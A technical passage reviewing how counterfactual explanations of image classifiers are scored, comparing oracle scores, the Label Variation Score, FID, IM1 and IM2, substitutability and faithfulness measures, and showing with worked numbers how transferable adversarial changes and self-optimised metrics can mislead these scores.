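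A graded variant multiplies the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the target class. This can rank two images in the opposite order from the oracle score. Suppose the target class is 4. If the explained classifier gives it a probability of 0.99 and the oracle gives it 0.49, with 0.51 for a 9, the product is 0.49, but the image is a failure under the oracle score. If both classifiers give it 0.51, the product is only 0.26, but the image is a full success under the oracle score. The product keeps information about confidence, but it is.reliable only if a probability means the same thing in both networks, which is often untrue. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used six classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The cut-off that best separated patients with and without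 it ranged from 0.10 for one classifier to 0.76 for another.

Disagreement between the classifiers is also hard to interpret, because the explained classifier may be the source of the problem. Väth and colleagues found that oracles rejected most counterfactuals for most of the classifiers they studied. They warn against blaming the counterfactual method, arguing that the scores are low because these classifiers rely on features with little real bearing on the class, which users ought to know. The oracle score therefore penalises counterfactuals that usefully expose such features.

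### Testing against a copy or a blurred image

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) added a copyright-style tag to photographs of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling, then trained a classifier on them. If the classifier relies on the tag, an accurate counterfactual may change the tag and leave the mouth unchanged. An oracle trained on ordinary photographs would then give the face the same label as before, which would not match the classifier's new label.

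Their non-adversarial rate replaces the oracle with a copy of the explained classifier, made by distillation: a new network, starting from different random weights, is trained to reproduce the classifier's outputs. The rate is the share of valid counterfactuals that also change the copy's decision. The copy should rely on the tag as the original does, but it should not share flaws specific to the original's weights. The rate therefore separates adversarial changes from those that correctly show the classifier's reliance on the tag better than an independent oracle can. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to what people see. Counterfactuals that only move the tag can get a perfect rate without looking any more or less like a smile.

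Bender and colleagues report validity separately, as the flip rate, and one of their experiments shows why this is necessary. On synthetic images of a square against a background, Jeanneret and colleagues' attack through a diffusion model had a non-adversarial rate of 100%, compared with 96.1% for Bender and colleagues' method. But the attack changed the classifier's decision in only 3.4% of cases, while Bender and colleagues' method changed it every time. Their method also uses a distilled copy of the classifier to guide its search, which may give it an advantage on a score that relies on another such copy.

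Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, do not use a second network. They blur each counterfactual slightly and measure validity again with the same explained classifier. The blur should remove faint speckling but leave a redrawn stroke in place, so they interpret a large drop in validity as a sign of adversarial changes. This "denoised validity" takes little computation, but it assumes that adversarial changes are fine in scale, not that they are specific to one model. A broad, smooth adversarial change could survive the blur, while a real but very thin stroke might not. Validity may also drop because the classifier is less accurate on blurred images, so the validity of blurred real images would be a useful comparison.

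### Label Variation Score

A single oracle can show that the intended class changed but not what else changed with it. Hvilshøj and colleagues designed the Label Variation Score (LVS) for data in which each image has several labels. They train a separate classifier for each label and compare its predictions before and after the change. For label $l$:

$$\mathrm{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_{JS}\bigl(o_l(x_i)\,\Vert\,o_l(x'_i)\bigr)$$

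Here $o_l(x_i)$ is the set of probabilities that the classifier for label $l$ gives to the original image, and $o_l(x'_i)$ is the set it gives to the counterfactual. The Jensen-Shannon divergence $d_{JS}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ are. It compares each of them with their average, $M$:

$$d_{JS}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

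With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they are completely opposed.

Hvilshøj and colleagues give the example of a face without makeup and a counterfactual that adds it. The prediction for makeup should change a great deal. The prediction for smiling should stay put, since makeup has nothing to do with whether someone smiles. Lipstick is a kind of makeup, so that prediction may reasonably change too. With invented probabilities, the three values might be:

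| Label | Probability before | Probability after | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Lipstick | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Smiling | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

A person has to judge which of these changes are acceptable. A high value for lipstick is fine, but a high value for smiling would be a fault. Hvilshøj and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an unexpected change can reveal a bias in the explained classifier. For example, if adding makeup also changed the prediction for smiling, the explained classifier might be using smiles as evidence of makeup.

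The score does not depend on the direction of the change. If the makeup classifier outputs 0.5 for the original face, a counterfactual that moves the output to 0.1 gets the same score as one that moves it to 0.9. For digits, a 9 that the classifier now labels a 7 would score about as well as one it labels a 4. A high LVS on the target label therefore shows that something relevant changed, but checking that it changed to the intended class requires validity or the oracle score.

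LVS also needs many labels. CelebA-HQ, the collection of celebrity faces in these experiments, has 40 yes-or-no labels per photograph. An MNIST image has only one, and Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest the simpler oracle score for such data. Even 40 labels leave out much of a photograph. For example, none of the classifiers is trained to detect a change to the background. Since makeup and lipstick tend to occur together, a lipstick classifier may also have learned to respond to eye shadow, so its score could rise even if the lips had not changed.

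### Effectiveness in causal image benchmarks

Research on causal image generation uses similar classifiers, but not to explain a classifier's decision. It aims to show how an image would have looked if some attribute of its subject, such as a person's age, had been different. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, point out that this task differs from explaining a classifier in both aim and method.

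They measure success by effectiveness, which uses one predictor per attribute, trained on real images. Each predictor estimates its attribute from the generated image, and the researchers compare the estimate with the value the attribute should have. For categorical attributes they report accuracy or F1, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and for numerical ones the mean absolute error.

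A causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others, determines what those values should be. In one data set of handwritten digits, stroke thickness affects brightness. If a method makes a digit thicker, its brightness should change by a predictable amount, and researchers can check this with the brightness predictor. They decide beforehand which changes to expect by drawing the graph, whereas with LVS a person decides afterwards that lipstick may change. This makes the score more objective only if the graph is right.

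The predictors can be wrong as well. Xing and colleagues trained a separate effusion classifier for each of the two directions from which chest X-rays are taken, because direction and disease are correlated in such data and a single classifier might have learned to detect the direction. In *DifCluE*, Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025) used a classifier for the 40 CelebA labels to check whether their counterfactuals had gained blond hair or a fringe. The classifier recognised only 81% of the real faces labelled blond. Counterfactuals as good as real photographs would presumably also score about 81%, so the predictor's accuracy on real images sets a practical ceiling on the score.

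Some explained models predict a quantity instead of a class, and agreement between two classifiers has no direct equivalent for them. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, give the example of asking how a person would look at age 20 or 80. Their search stops once the explained model's prediction is within 0.05 of the requested value on the model's own scale. As with validity, a small error on the explained model mostly confirms that the search worked. An oracle error, which measures how far a second model's prediction is from the requested value, can replace the oracle score. If the target age is 80 and the explained model predicts 79, but a second model predicts 52, the change has probably exploited a peculiarity of the first model.

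### Training a classifier on the counterfactuals

The oracles and predictors described so far learn from real images. Two further scores require training a new classifier on the counterfactuals. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) use both in *DISSECT*. The DISSECT method produces several counterfactuals per image, each changing a different concept.

The first is a classifier that learns to tell real images from generated ones. If it does no better than chance, which is 50% when there are equal numbers of each, the counterfactuals count as realistic. DISSECT already contains a network that does this task, the discriminator that its image generator is trained against. Ghandeharioun and colleagues still train a new classifier afterwards, because the generator was trained to fool that particular discriminator, so the discriminator's accuracy can be misleading.

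Like FID, this check measures realism and ignores class, so unaltered photographs would pass. It also can't distinguish between methods once the classifier's accuracy falls to chance. On synthetic images of skin lesions, accuracy was 50.0% for DISSECT and 50.1% for an earlier method, although their FIDs differed (27.5 and 23.8). The classifier's precision and recall were 0 both times, which suggests that it gave every image the same label. Accuracy at chance may therefore mean that the images are convincing or that the classifier failed to learn.

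The second score, substitutability, does depend on class. To compute it, researchers train a classifier only on generated images and test it on real ones. If a method's supposed 4s are really speckled 9s, a classifier trained on them should do badly on real 4s. On CelebA faces, a classifier trained on real photographs identified smiling with 92.7% accuracy. A classifier trained on DISSECT's images reached 91.9%, and one trained on a weaker method's images reached 52.8%, barely better than guessing.

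Substitutability can conflict with measures of realism. In a comparison by Jain and colleagues, their method had a better FID than DISSECT (9.26 against 11.0) but worse substitutability (88.1% against 91.9%). A generator that ignored its input would score well on substitutability, as it would on $\mathrm{FID}_t$.

### Using several oracles

A score based on one oracle depends on that classifier's quirks, so Väth and colleagues use several classifiers with different designs and report the result for each. For one large classifier of photographs, 95% of the counterfactuals were valid, but the trained oracles assigned 28%, 36%, 40% or 54% of the counterfactuals to the target class, depending on the oracle. The average, about 40%, is less sensitive to the choice of any one oracle, but it hides the differences between them and gives a poor classifier as much weight as a good one. Väth and colleagues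 mention merging the oracles into a single ensemble as an alternative.

The oracles should differ in more than their starting weights. Hvilshøj and colleagues repeated their MNIST scoring with ten differently initialised models and found that the differences between counterfactual methods persisted, but they note that all ten had the same architecture. Such a test averages out random variation in training but not any weakness of the shared architecture.

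Xing and colleagues scored their chest X-rays with six publicly available classifiers that differed in design, training and image resolution. On the same images, the share in which their own method changed the effusion diagnosis ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, depending on the classifier. The ranking of methods was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.949 between classifiers. A ranking based on several classifiers therefore deserves more trust than any single percentage, at least for effusion, the only attribute for which they had six classifiers.

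Averaging cannot remove a fault that all the oracles share. In that comparison, one method scored highest with all six oracles, but its developers had fine-tuned it to score well with five other classifiers. It changed the diagnosis in 63% to 77% of cases, compared with 26% to 44% for a version without the fine-tuning. Either the fine-tuning produced more convincing signs of disease, or it found changes that chest X-ray classifiers in general respond to. Adding more classifiers of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

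## How a score can improve while the explanation does not

A proxy score can improve because the counterfactuals have become easier to read, or because a method produces images that suit the formula. Researchers have given several reasons to expect the second, and simple arithmetic shows how much each reason can explain.

### Changes too small to see

Hvilshøj and colleagues suspect that IM1 favours methods that barely change the input, because an autoencoder that fails to reproduce a tiny change adds almost nothing to its error. The underlying argument is about continuity. An autoencoder is a continuous function, so it rebuilds two nearly identical images in nearly the same way. Let $r(x)=\lVert x-AE(x)\rVert_2$ be the size of a network's error on the original image, and suppose the network never enlarges the difference between two images by more than a factor of $L$. For any change $\delta$,

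$$\bigl|r(x+\delta)-r(x)\bigr|\le(1+L)\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

As the change to the image shrinks, the reconstruction errors of both networks in IM1 approach their values for the original image. The counterfactual's IM1 score therefore approaches the original image's score, whatever class the explained classifier assigns to the counterfactual.

A small change to the original image does not produce a good IM1 just because the score is continuous. The original is a 9, so the 9-network should rebuild it better than the 4-network does. If the squared errors are 10 and 20, the original's IM1 is 2, and a faintly speckled copy correctly gets a similarly poor score of about 2. Continuity is a bigger problem for scores that ignore class, such as FID and closeness, because they rate the original highly and so rate a near copy highly too.

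IM1 fails when the two class networks rebuild every image about equally well, because the ratio is then near 1 for the original, the speckled copy and a proper counterfactual alike. The MNIST autoencoders that Schut and colleagues used, which follow Van Looveren and Klaise's design, compress the 784 pixels to a 14-by-14 grid of numbers, each computed from one patch of the image. A quarter as many numbers as pixels may be enough for a network trained on 4s to store most of the strokes in a 9. Faces with and without makeup have even more in common than 9s and 4s, and on CelebA-HQ the three methods that Hvilshøj and colleagues compared had mean IM1 values between 0.98 and 1.03.

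Noise can also improve IM1 directly. Neither network has learned to reproduce speckling, so both will remove most of it, and both squared errors will grow by about the same amount. If that amount is 10, the errors of 20 and 10 become 30 and 20, and IM1 falls from 2 to 1.5 although the image has become worse. Such noise cannot push IM1 below 1, and it would worsen the score of a proper 4 that started at 0.5. But all six of Van Looveren and Klaise's MNIST averages lie above 1, where noise lowers the score. Researchers could check for both problems by also reporting IM1 for the unaltered originals and for originals with random noise, measured against the same target classes.

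### Adversarial changes that transfer

The oracle score assumes that adversarial changes are specific to one model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason to doubt this. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

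$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a change to the image too small for a person to notice can make the feature indicate the wrong class.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues changed each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly, so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the photographs look mislabelled. Classifiers trained on them still labelled 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when every true class had its own fixed wrong class. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The faint changes therefore contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs, and a second network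 trained on ordinary photographs will probably learn them too. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most were also those that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

This result also casts doubt on substitutability, a score computed by training a classifier on counterfactuals and testing it on real images. A classifier trained on speckled 9s labelled as 4s might do much better on real 4s than the appearance of those 9s suggests.

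Some adversarial changes do stay specific to one model. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that no good classifier could learn from them. An oracle would reject those. What matters is how many of a method's adversarial counterfactuals transfer. Let $\pi$ be the share of valid counterfactuals that are meaningful, $m$ the share of those that the oracle accepts, and $\tau$ the share of the adversarial ones that it accepts. By Bayes' rule, the proportion of accepted counterfactuals that are meaningful is

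$$P(\text{meaningful}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)\tau}$$

The denominator is the oracle score. In three invented cases, with $m$ fixed at 95%:

| Method | Meaningful | Adversarial ones that transfer | Oracle score | Meaningful among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 62.5% | 76% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 87.5% | 54% |
| C | 80% | 30% | 82% | 93% |

Methods A and B produce equally many meaningful images, but B has a much higher score because its failures transfer. B even outranks C, which is plainly better. The oracle score would rank the methods correctly if they all had the same transfer rate, but their rates may differ, since some methods spread faint changes over the whole image and others make broad changes through a generative network.

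Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) concede in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that their own measures have this weakness. The measures rely on a distilled copy of the explained classifier and on an oracle, and the researchers call them "structurally blind" to changes that alter the decision but not the meaning, as long as those changes transfer between models. They suspect that such changes explain the high scores of the strongest rival method, which some of the researchers had developed earlier. On faces, 96.5% of that method's valid counterfactuals also changed the copy's decision, although the method often painted masks and textures that no real face has. The researchers judged the images themselves, and they say that a blinded human study would close a gap in their evaluation.

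Realism scores such as FID are computed over a set of images, so they can improve without improving the single explanation a user sees. A counterfactual can also score well on proximity by making many small changes across the image, which tell the user little, instead of the one clear change that would make it readable.

Gain, the measure they trust most, tests whether counterfactuals help to repair a classifier. They train a classifier on data with a planted shortcut, such as blond hair that nearly always goes with one sex. They add counterfactuals to the training data, continue training, and measure accuracy on real images in which the two attributes are balanced. Gain is the share of the classifier's original error that this removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 90% is a Gain of 50%.

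Bender and colleagues consider Gain immune to transferable changes because the classifier learns nothing from them. Ilyas and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn a good deal from such changes, but they labelled each image with its new class. The repair procedure keeps the original label and adds a counterfactual only if a teacher (a person or an unbiased classifier) decides that its true class has not changed. This resembles adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, and it might make the classifier harder to fool without removing the shortcut. Gain is therefore probably the safest of these measures, but it is narrow. Bender and colleagues call it coarse and dependent on the teacher.

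### How far a different oracle helps

One way to address the transfer problem is to give the oracle a different design or different training data. A different design should help somewhat, since Ilyas and colleagues found that transfer rates vary with the design. But adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data, because the samples share non-robust features. Digits written with other pens and scanned on other scanners might share fewer of these features, but an oracle trained on them might also misread more of the good counterfactuals, which would lower $m$.

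Agreement between oracles is a weaker reply. In the chest X-ray comparison by Xing and colleagues, the methods ranked almost identically under six classifiers, despite large differences in the classifiers' skill. The chance that a classifier scored a random patient with effusion higher than one without it ranged from 0.756 to 0.864. The ranking therefore does not depend on having an excellent oracle. However, the classifiers could also agree because they share non-robust features, and four of the six came from one software library.

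The number of classes also matters. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) notes that transferable attacks are much harder to design when they must produce a particular class than when any wrong class will do. An oracle that misclassifies a speckled 9 from MNIST can give any of nine wrong labels, and only one of them is the target, 4. With two classes, such as smiling and not smiling, any error produces the target class. The oracle score should therefore be more trustworthy for digits than for yes-or-no attributes of faces.

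The most promising remedy is an adversarially trained oracle. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are, while adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst permitted change to each image. This makes the network rely less on non-robust features, but it can also lower accuracy, because those features help with ordinary images. Suppose such an oracle accepts 85% of meaningful counterfactuals and 10% of adversarial ones. For a method that produces equal numbers of each, the oracle score falls to 47.5%, but 89% of the accepted images are meaningful. Adversarial training protects only against changes up to the size used in training, and researchers define that size by a formula, not by what people notice.

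*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports that adversarial examples built on an adversarially trained classifier transfer better than those built on an ordinary one, because robust features are more universal. Schut and colleagues train their explained classifier this way, so oracles should agree with their counterfactuals more often. Some of that agreement may reflect better explanations, since robust features tend to be more meaningful to people, but we cannot determine how much from the oracle score.

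### Faithful counterfactuals that look wrong

A low score can mislead as much as a high one. If only the explained classifier uses a shortcut, such as the copyright-style tag, an independent oracle rejects a counterfactual that correctly exposes it. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from $p(x\mid y')$, the true distribution of images in the target class, and faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x\mid y')$, the distribution that the explained classifier, with weights $\theta$, has learned for that class.

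They illustrate the difference with an image of a 9 that three methods turned into a 7. The classifier being explained was very confident that all three results were 7s. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original, Schut and colleagues' method something like an adversarial example, and REVISE a believable 7. REVISE searches among the codes of a separate generative network, so the believable strokes may reflect what that network has learned about 7s. The REVISE image would score highest on realism even if it is the least informative about the classifier.

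To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues draw samples of what the classifier has learned about a class. They start from a random image, repeatedly adjust it to raise the classifier's output for the target class, and add a little noise at each step. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples. Implausibility is its average distance to real examples of the target class. They compared REVISE with their own method, ECCCo, which keeps the search close to what the classifier has learned. On data about Californian housing, the results depended on the classifier (lower is better):

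| Explained classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |

The more faithful method was far less plausible for the ordinary networks, but this conflict nearly disappeared for networks that had learned the data well enough to generate it. The evidence on images is weaker. On MNIST with a simple network, ECCCo was again the most faithful and least plausible of five methods, but unfaithfulness ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248, while implausibility ranged from 0.301 to 0.420.

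Ilyas and colleagues similarly conclude, from a different argument, that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on non-robust features. Developers can change the model rather than the explanation. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes training classifiers on faithful counterfactuals to make those counterfactuals more plausible. It presents ECCCo as better suited to this than REVISE, because a classifier is unlikely to learn much from counterfactuals that depend largely on a separate network.

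Anyone explaining a classifier that someone else has already trained must decide what the explanation is for. Bender and colleagues (2025) argue that a low-quality image that clearly reveals the features a classifier uses is more useful than a high-quality one that does not. The repair procedure behind Gain applies the same principle. The teacher discards counterfactuals in which the true class has changed and keeps those in which only a shortcut has changed. An oracle score would count the discarded counterfactuals as successes and the kept ones as failures.

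Researchers disagree about which quality such agreement measures. Liedeker and colleagues present the oracle score as a measure of plausibility, while Bender and colleagues use agreement with a distilled copy to measure fidelity to the explained classifier. A method that is good at exposing shortcuts should score well against the distilled copy and badly against an independent oracle.

### Methods that optimise their own score

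Many methods are scored on something they were built to optimise. Van Looveren and Klaise's search can include an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the IM1 and IM2 scores for its results are also computed with autoencoders. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses the criteria that guide its search for counterfactuals in tabular data as evaluation measures too. Sevellec and colleagues train CounterFlow with a term that rewards the explained classifier's confidence in the target class, so CounterFlow's high validity mainly confirms that training worked. ECCCo's search raises the classifier output that is also used to generate the samples for measuring faithfulness.

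Optimising a score can exploit parts of the formula that are unrelated to quality. If the 4-network's squared error stays at 20 while the 9-network's rises from 10 to 25, IM1 falls from 2 to 0.8. The image has become less like a 9 but no more like a 4. A search with access to both networks would find such images easily, much as an attack finds adversarial examples.

Hvilshøj and colleagues guard against this by using one set of autoencoders to generate counterfactuals and another, with different starting weights, to score them. This prevents a search from exploiting the exact weights of the scoring networks. But both sets share a design and training data, so the problem of transfer remains, though it is milder.

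In practice, using an autoencoder in the search seems to give a method only a modest advantage on IM1 and IM2, which are also computed with autoencoders. In Van Looveren and Klaise's experiment, adding the autoencoder term to a search with prototypes made both scores worse, although they also changed another setting. In Schut and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, their method, which uses no autoencoder, had a better mean IM1 than Van Looveren and Klaise's (0.98 against 1.12).

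Schut and colleagues' method depends instead on the explained classifier's uncertainty, and they justify it with a short proof. Their classifier is an ensemble, a group of networks whose predicted probabilities they average to get $\bar p$. They measure its uncertainty about an image by predictive entropy:

$$h(x')=-\sum_{y}\bar p(y\mid x')\log\bar p(y\mid x')$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. It is high if the networks' predictions differ, which tends to happen far from the training data, or if each network splits its probability between classes, as with a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Schut and colleagues therefore treat low entropy as a sign that a counterfactual is realistic and unambiguous.

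They could have added entropy to the search as a penalty, but their proposition shows that this is unnecessary. The search already minimises the cross-entropy, $-\log\bar p(y'\mid x')$, which reaches its minimum of 0 when the target class has probability 1. Every other class then has probability 0, so the entropy is also at its minimum of 0.

A real classifier of this type never assigns a probability of exactly 1, and the search stops at 0.99, but the result still holds. With ten classes, the entropy at that point is at most 0.08, compared with a maximum of 2.30. However, cross-entropy and entropy are both low only at the end of the search. If 4 and 9 are the only candidates and the probability of a 4 rises from 0.01 through 0.5 to 0.99, cross-entropy falls steadily from 4.61 to 0.01. Entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.69 and then returns to 0.06, so the finished counterfactual has the same entropy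 as the original 9.

The proposition does not establish that an image is readable, because it holds for any classifier of this type, including one that is 99% confident that a speckled 9 is a 4. Linking it to readability requires also assuming that the classifier becomes uncertain when an image is unlike its training data, and that people find images like the training data easy to read. Schut and colleagues tested the first assumption on the breast tumour data. A single network's entropy did not separate real measurements from random numbers, but that of an ensemble of 50 adversarially trained networks separated them clearly. The assumption failed when Altmeyer and colleagues applied the method to a single network with no special training, which was highly confident that their altered 9 was a 7 even though the image looked adversarial.

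## Tests on images whose quality is already known

Researchers can check whether these failures happen in practice, without hiring raters, by scoring images whose ranking people already accept. A real 4 shows what a 4 looks like better than a random scribble does, and a 9 redrawn as a 4 is a better explanation than a 9 with faint speckling. A score that puts such pairs in the wrong order is faulty. But the test depends on the agreed ranking being right, and a score that passes on easy comparisons may still fail on harder ones.

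### Real digits against unrelated images

Schut and colleagues ran a test of this kind before choosing a score for their method. The good cases were real MNIST training images of the target class, which they treat as "gold standard" counterfactuals. The bad cases were random images from EMNIST, a related dataset that adds handwritten letters. The autoencoders were trained only on MNIST. IM1 differed significantly between the two groups at the 5% level, but IM2 did not, so they reported only IM1.

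IM1 had an easy test. The good cases were training images, so the target-class network had probably learned from those same digits. The bad cases were letters, which neither class network had learned from, so both should rebuild them about equally badly, giving a ratio near 1. More importantly, when a method fails on a 9, the result usually still looks like a 9, not a letter. The test left out the cases that matter most in practice, which are unaltered originals and speckled ones.

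IM2's failure is more informative because the comparison was so easy. However, the paper's formula for IM2 compares the all-digit network with the source-class network, while the text beside it describes the target-class network, as in the original definition. If the code followed the formula, Schut and colleagues tested a different score.

### An adversarial attack as the bad case

The main results in the same paper contain a second test, although Schut and colleagues do not present it as one. They compared their method with the prototype search of Van Looveren and Klaise and with an adversarial attack, which repeatedly changes whichever feature most affects the classifier's output. They say outright that the attack does not produce realistic explanations, so a good interpretability score should put it last. The mean IM1 values, where lower is meant to be better, were:

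| Data | Adversarial attack | Prototype search | Schut and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Breast tumours | 1.06 | 2.81 | 0.89 |
| Boston housing | 1.50 | 2.55 | 0.85 |

Each value is an average over ten runs on 100 test cases. The housing data describe suburbs of Boston, and the classifier predicts whether a suburb's median house price is above or below the middle of the range.

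IM1 ranked Schut and colleagues' method first on all three data sets, and their example digits do look better than the attack's. But IM1 also scored the attack about the same as the prototype search on MNIST, where the gap of 0.01 is well within the variation between runs, and far better than the prototype search on both tabular data sets. Either IM1 gives the attack too good a score, or the prototype search did badly in these experiments.

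There is some evidence that the prototype search did badly on the digits. Schut and colleagues thought its images looked less realistic than those in the original paper. They had assigned each image a random target class from a list of suitable ones, whereas the original search could aim for the nearest class, which is easier. If the prototype images were about as poor as the attack's, 1.11 and 1.12 are reasonable scores.

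That explanation can't apply to the tumour data, because with two classes there is only one possible target. Van Looveren and Klaise reported an IM1 of 0.94 for the prototype search on these data, or 0.88 without the prediction term. Schut and colleagues' 2.81 is worse even than the 2.07 that Van Looveren and Klaise reported for a search without prototypes.

Schut and colleagues tried to find out why their values differed from the original ones. They used the published code with the original settings, standardised the inputs in the same way, and looked through the counterfactuals to check that they were reasonable. The original result came from only 19 tumours, with five runs each, so they repeated their own experiment with 19 tumours, but they still could not reproduce the original values.

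Several differences remain. Schut and colleagues explained an ensemble of 20 networks instead of a single network, and trained on about 400 tumours instead of the original 550. They also standardised the data for the prototype search but scaled it from 0 to 1 for their own method. If they scored the results on those separate scales, part of the gap could come from scaling. The published results are not enough to separate these causes. But IM1 for the same method on the same data set differed by about 1.9 between the two papers, as much as the biggest gap between methods in either paper. An IM1 value copied from another paper is therefore a poor baseline.

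### Three methods and a data set with a planted answer

Hvilshøj and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind. They picked three methods expected to produce counterfactuals of different quality and checked whether the scores reflected the difference. One was a plain search modelled on Wachter and colleagues' method, which makes small changes that look adversarial. Another was the prototype search. They expected its images to fall in the middle, but in most cases they looked about as poor as the plain search's.

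The third was their own method, which Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, had introduced a few months earlier. It explains an invertible neural network, a classifier whose internal code for an image contains everything needed to rebuild that image exactly. If $g(x)$ is the code for image $x$, and $\bar\mu_s$ and $\bar\mu_t$ are the average codes of the source and target classes, the counterfactual is

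$$x'=g^{-1}\bigl(g(x)+\alpha(\bar\mu_t-\bar\mu_s)\bigr)$$

Averaging over many 9s should cancel out slant, size and thickness and leave what 9s have in common. Adding the difference between the two averages should then change the class and keep the handwriting. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. One value puts the image exactly on the boundary between the classes, where even a person might be unsure which digit it shows. The comparison used a larger value, which makes the classifier confident.

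The easiest of the three data sets was FakeMNIST, which Hvilshøj and colleagues had built for the ECINN paper. They gave every MNIST image a new random label and marked the label with a white dot in one of the top ten pixels of the left-hand column. An image with the new label 5 has a dot in the sixth pixel, whatever digit it shows. Fewer than 2% of the pixels carry information about the label, so a classifier can only learn to predict the label from the dot. To change the label from 5 to 0, a counterfactual should move the dot to the top pixel and leave the digit unchanged.

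The other two data sets were ordinary MNIST and CelebA-HQ, with faces reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and makeup as the attribute to add or remove. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored only valid counterfactuals. Their FID uses features from a small network of the same design as the classifier that the two searches explain. Lower is better for every score here except the oracle score:

| Data | Method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle score |
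|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | Plain search | 1.22 | 0.49 | 252.5 | 88.3% |
| FakeMNIST | Prototype search | 1.03 | 1.23 | 310.0 | 55.5% |
| FakeMNIST | ECINN | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 100.0% |
| MNIST | Plain search | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.2 | 73.4% |
| MNIST | Prototype search | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.4 | 37.7% |
| MNIST | ECINN | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.7 | 93.1% |
| CelebA-HQ | Plain search | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
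| CelebA-HQ | Prototype search | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
| CelebA-HQ | ECINN | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

On FakeMNIST, ECINN ranked first on every score, and it did move the dot and leave the digit alone. The Label Variation Score (LVS) showed this most directly, because it used one classifier for the planted label and another for the digit. ECINN scored high on the label and zero on the digit. Both search methods changed the planted label less and also altered the digit.

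Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that all the scores behave as they should on data this simple. However, FakeMNIST can't test for the failure that worried them most, a good score for a tiny change, because the correct change is also tiny. Moving a white dot alters two pixels, so a perfect counterfactual would score about 3.4 on the paper's distance measure (the sum of the absolute changes plus their Euclidean length). ECINN averaged 6.8, the plain search 11.6 and the prototype search 47.4, so a score that only rewarded small changes would also have put ECINN first.

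The scores also differed on which method came second. It was the prototype search on IM1 and the plain search on IM2, FID and the oracle score. The planted answer does not establish which of these two bad methods is worse, so the difference is not evidence against any particular score.

### Digits

On ordinary MNIST, a good counterfactual has to redraw strokes, so higher quality no longer goes with a smaller change to the image. ECINN's counterfactuals were an average distance of 99 from the originals, compared with 16 for the plain search. ECINN still scored best on IM1, IM2 and the oracle score. The two searches had the same IM1 value, which fits the researchers' view that the images from both looked about equally poor.

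FID wrongly ranked the plain search above ECINN (50.2 against 90.7, where lower is better), even though the target digit is much easier to recognise in ECINN's images. Hvilshøj and colleagues write that FID favoured both the plain search and the prototype search over ECINN, but in their table the prototype search has by far the worst FID.

The oracle score also differed widely between the two searches, at 73% and 38%. If their images are about equally hard to read, readability can't explain this gap. The most likely cause is that the plain search's changes transfer better to a second network.

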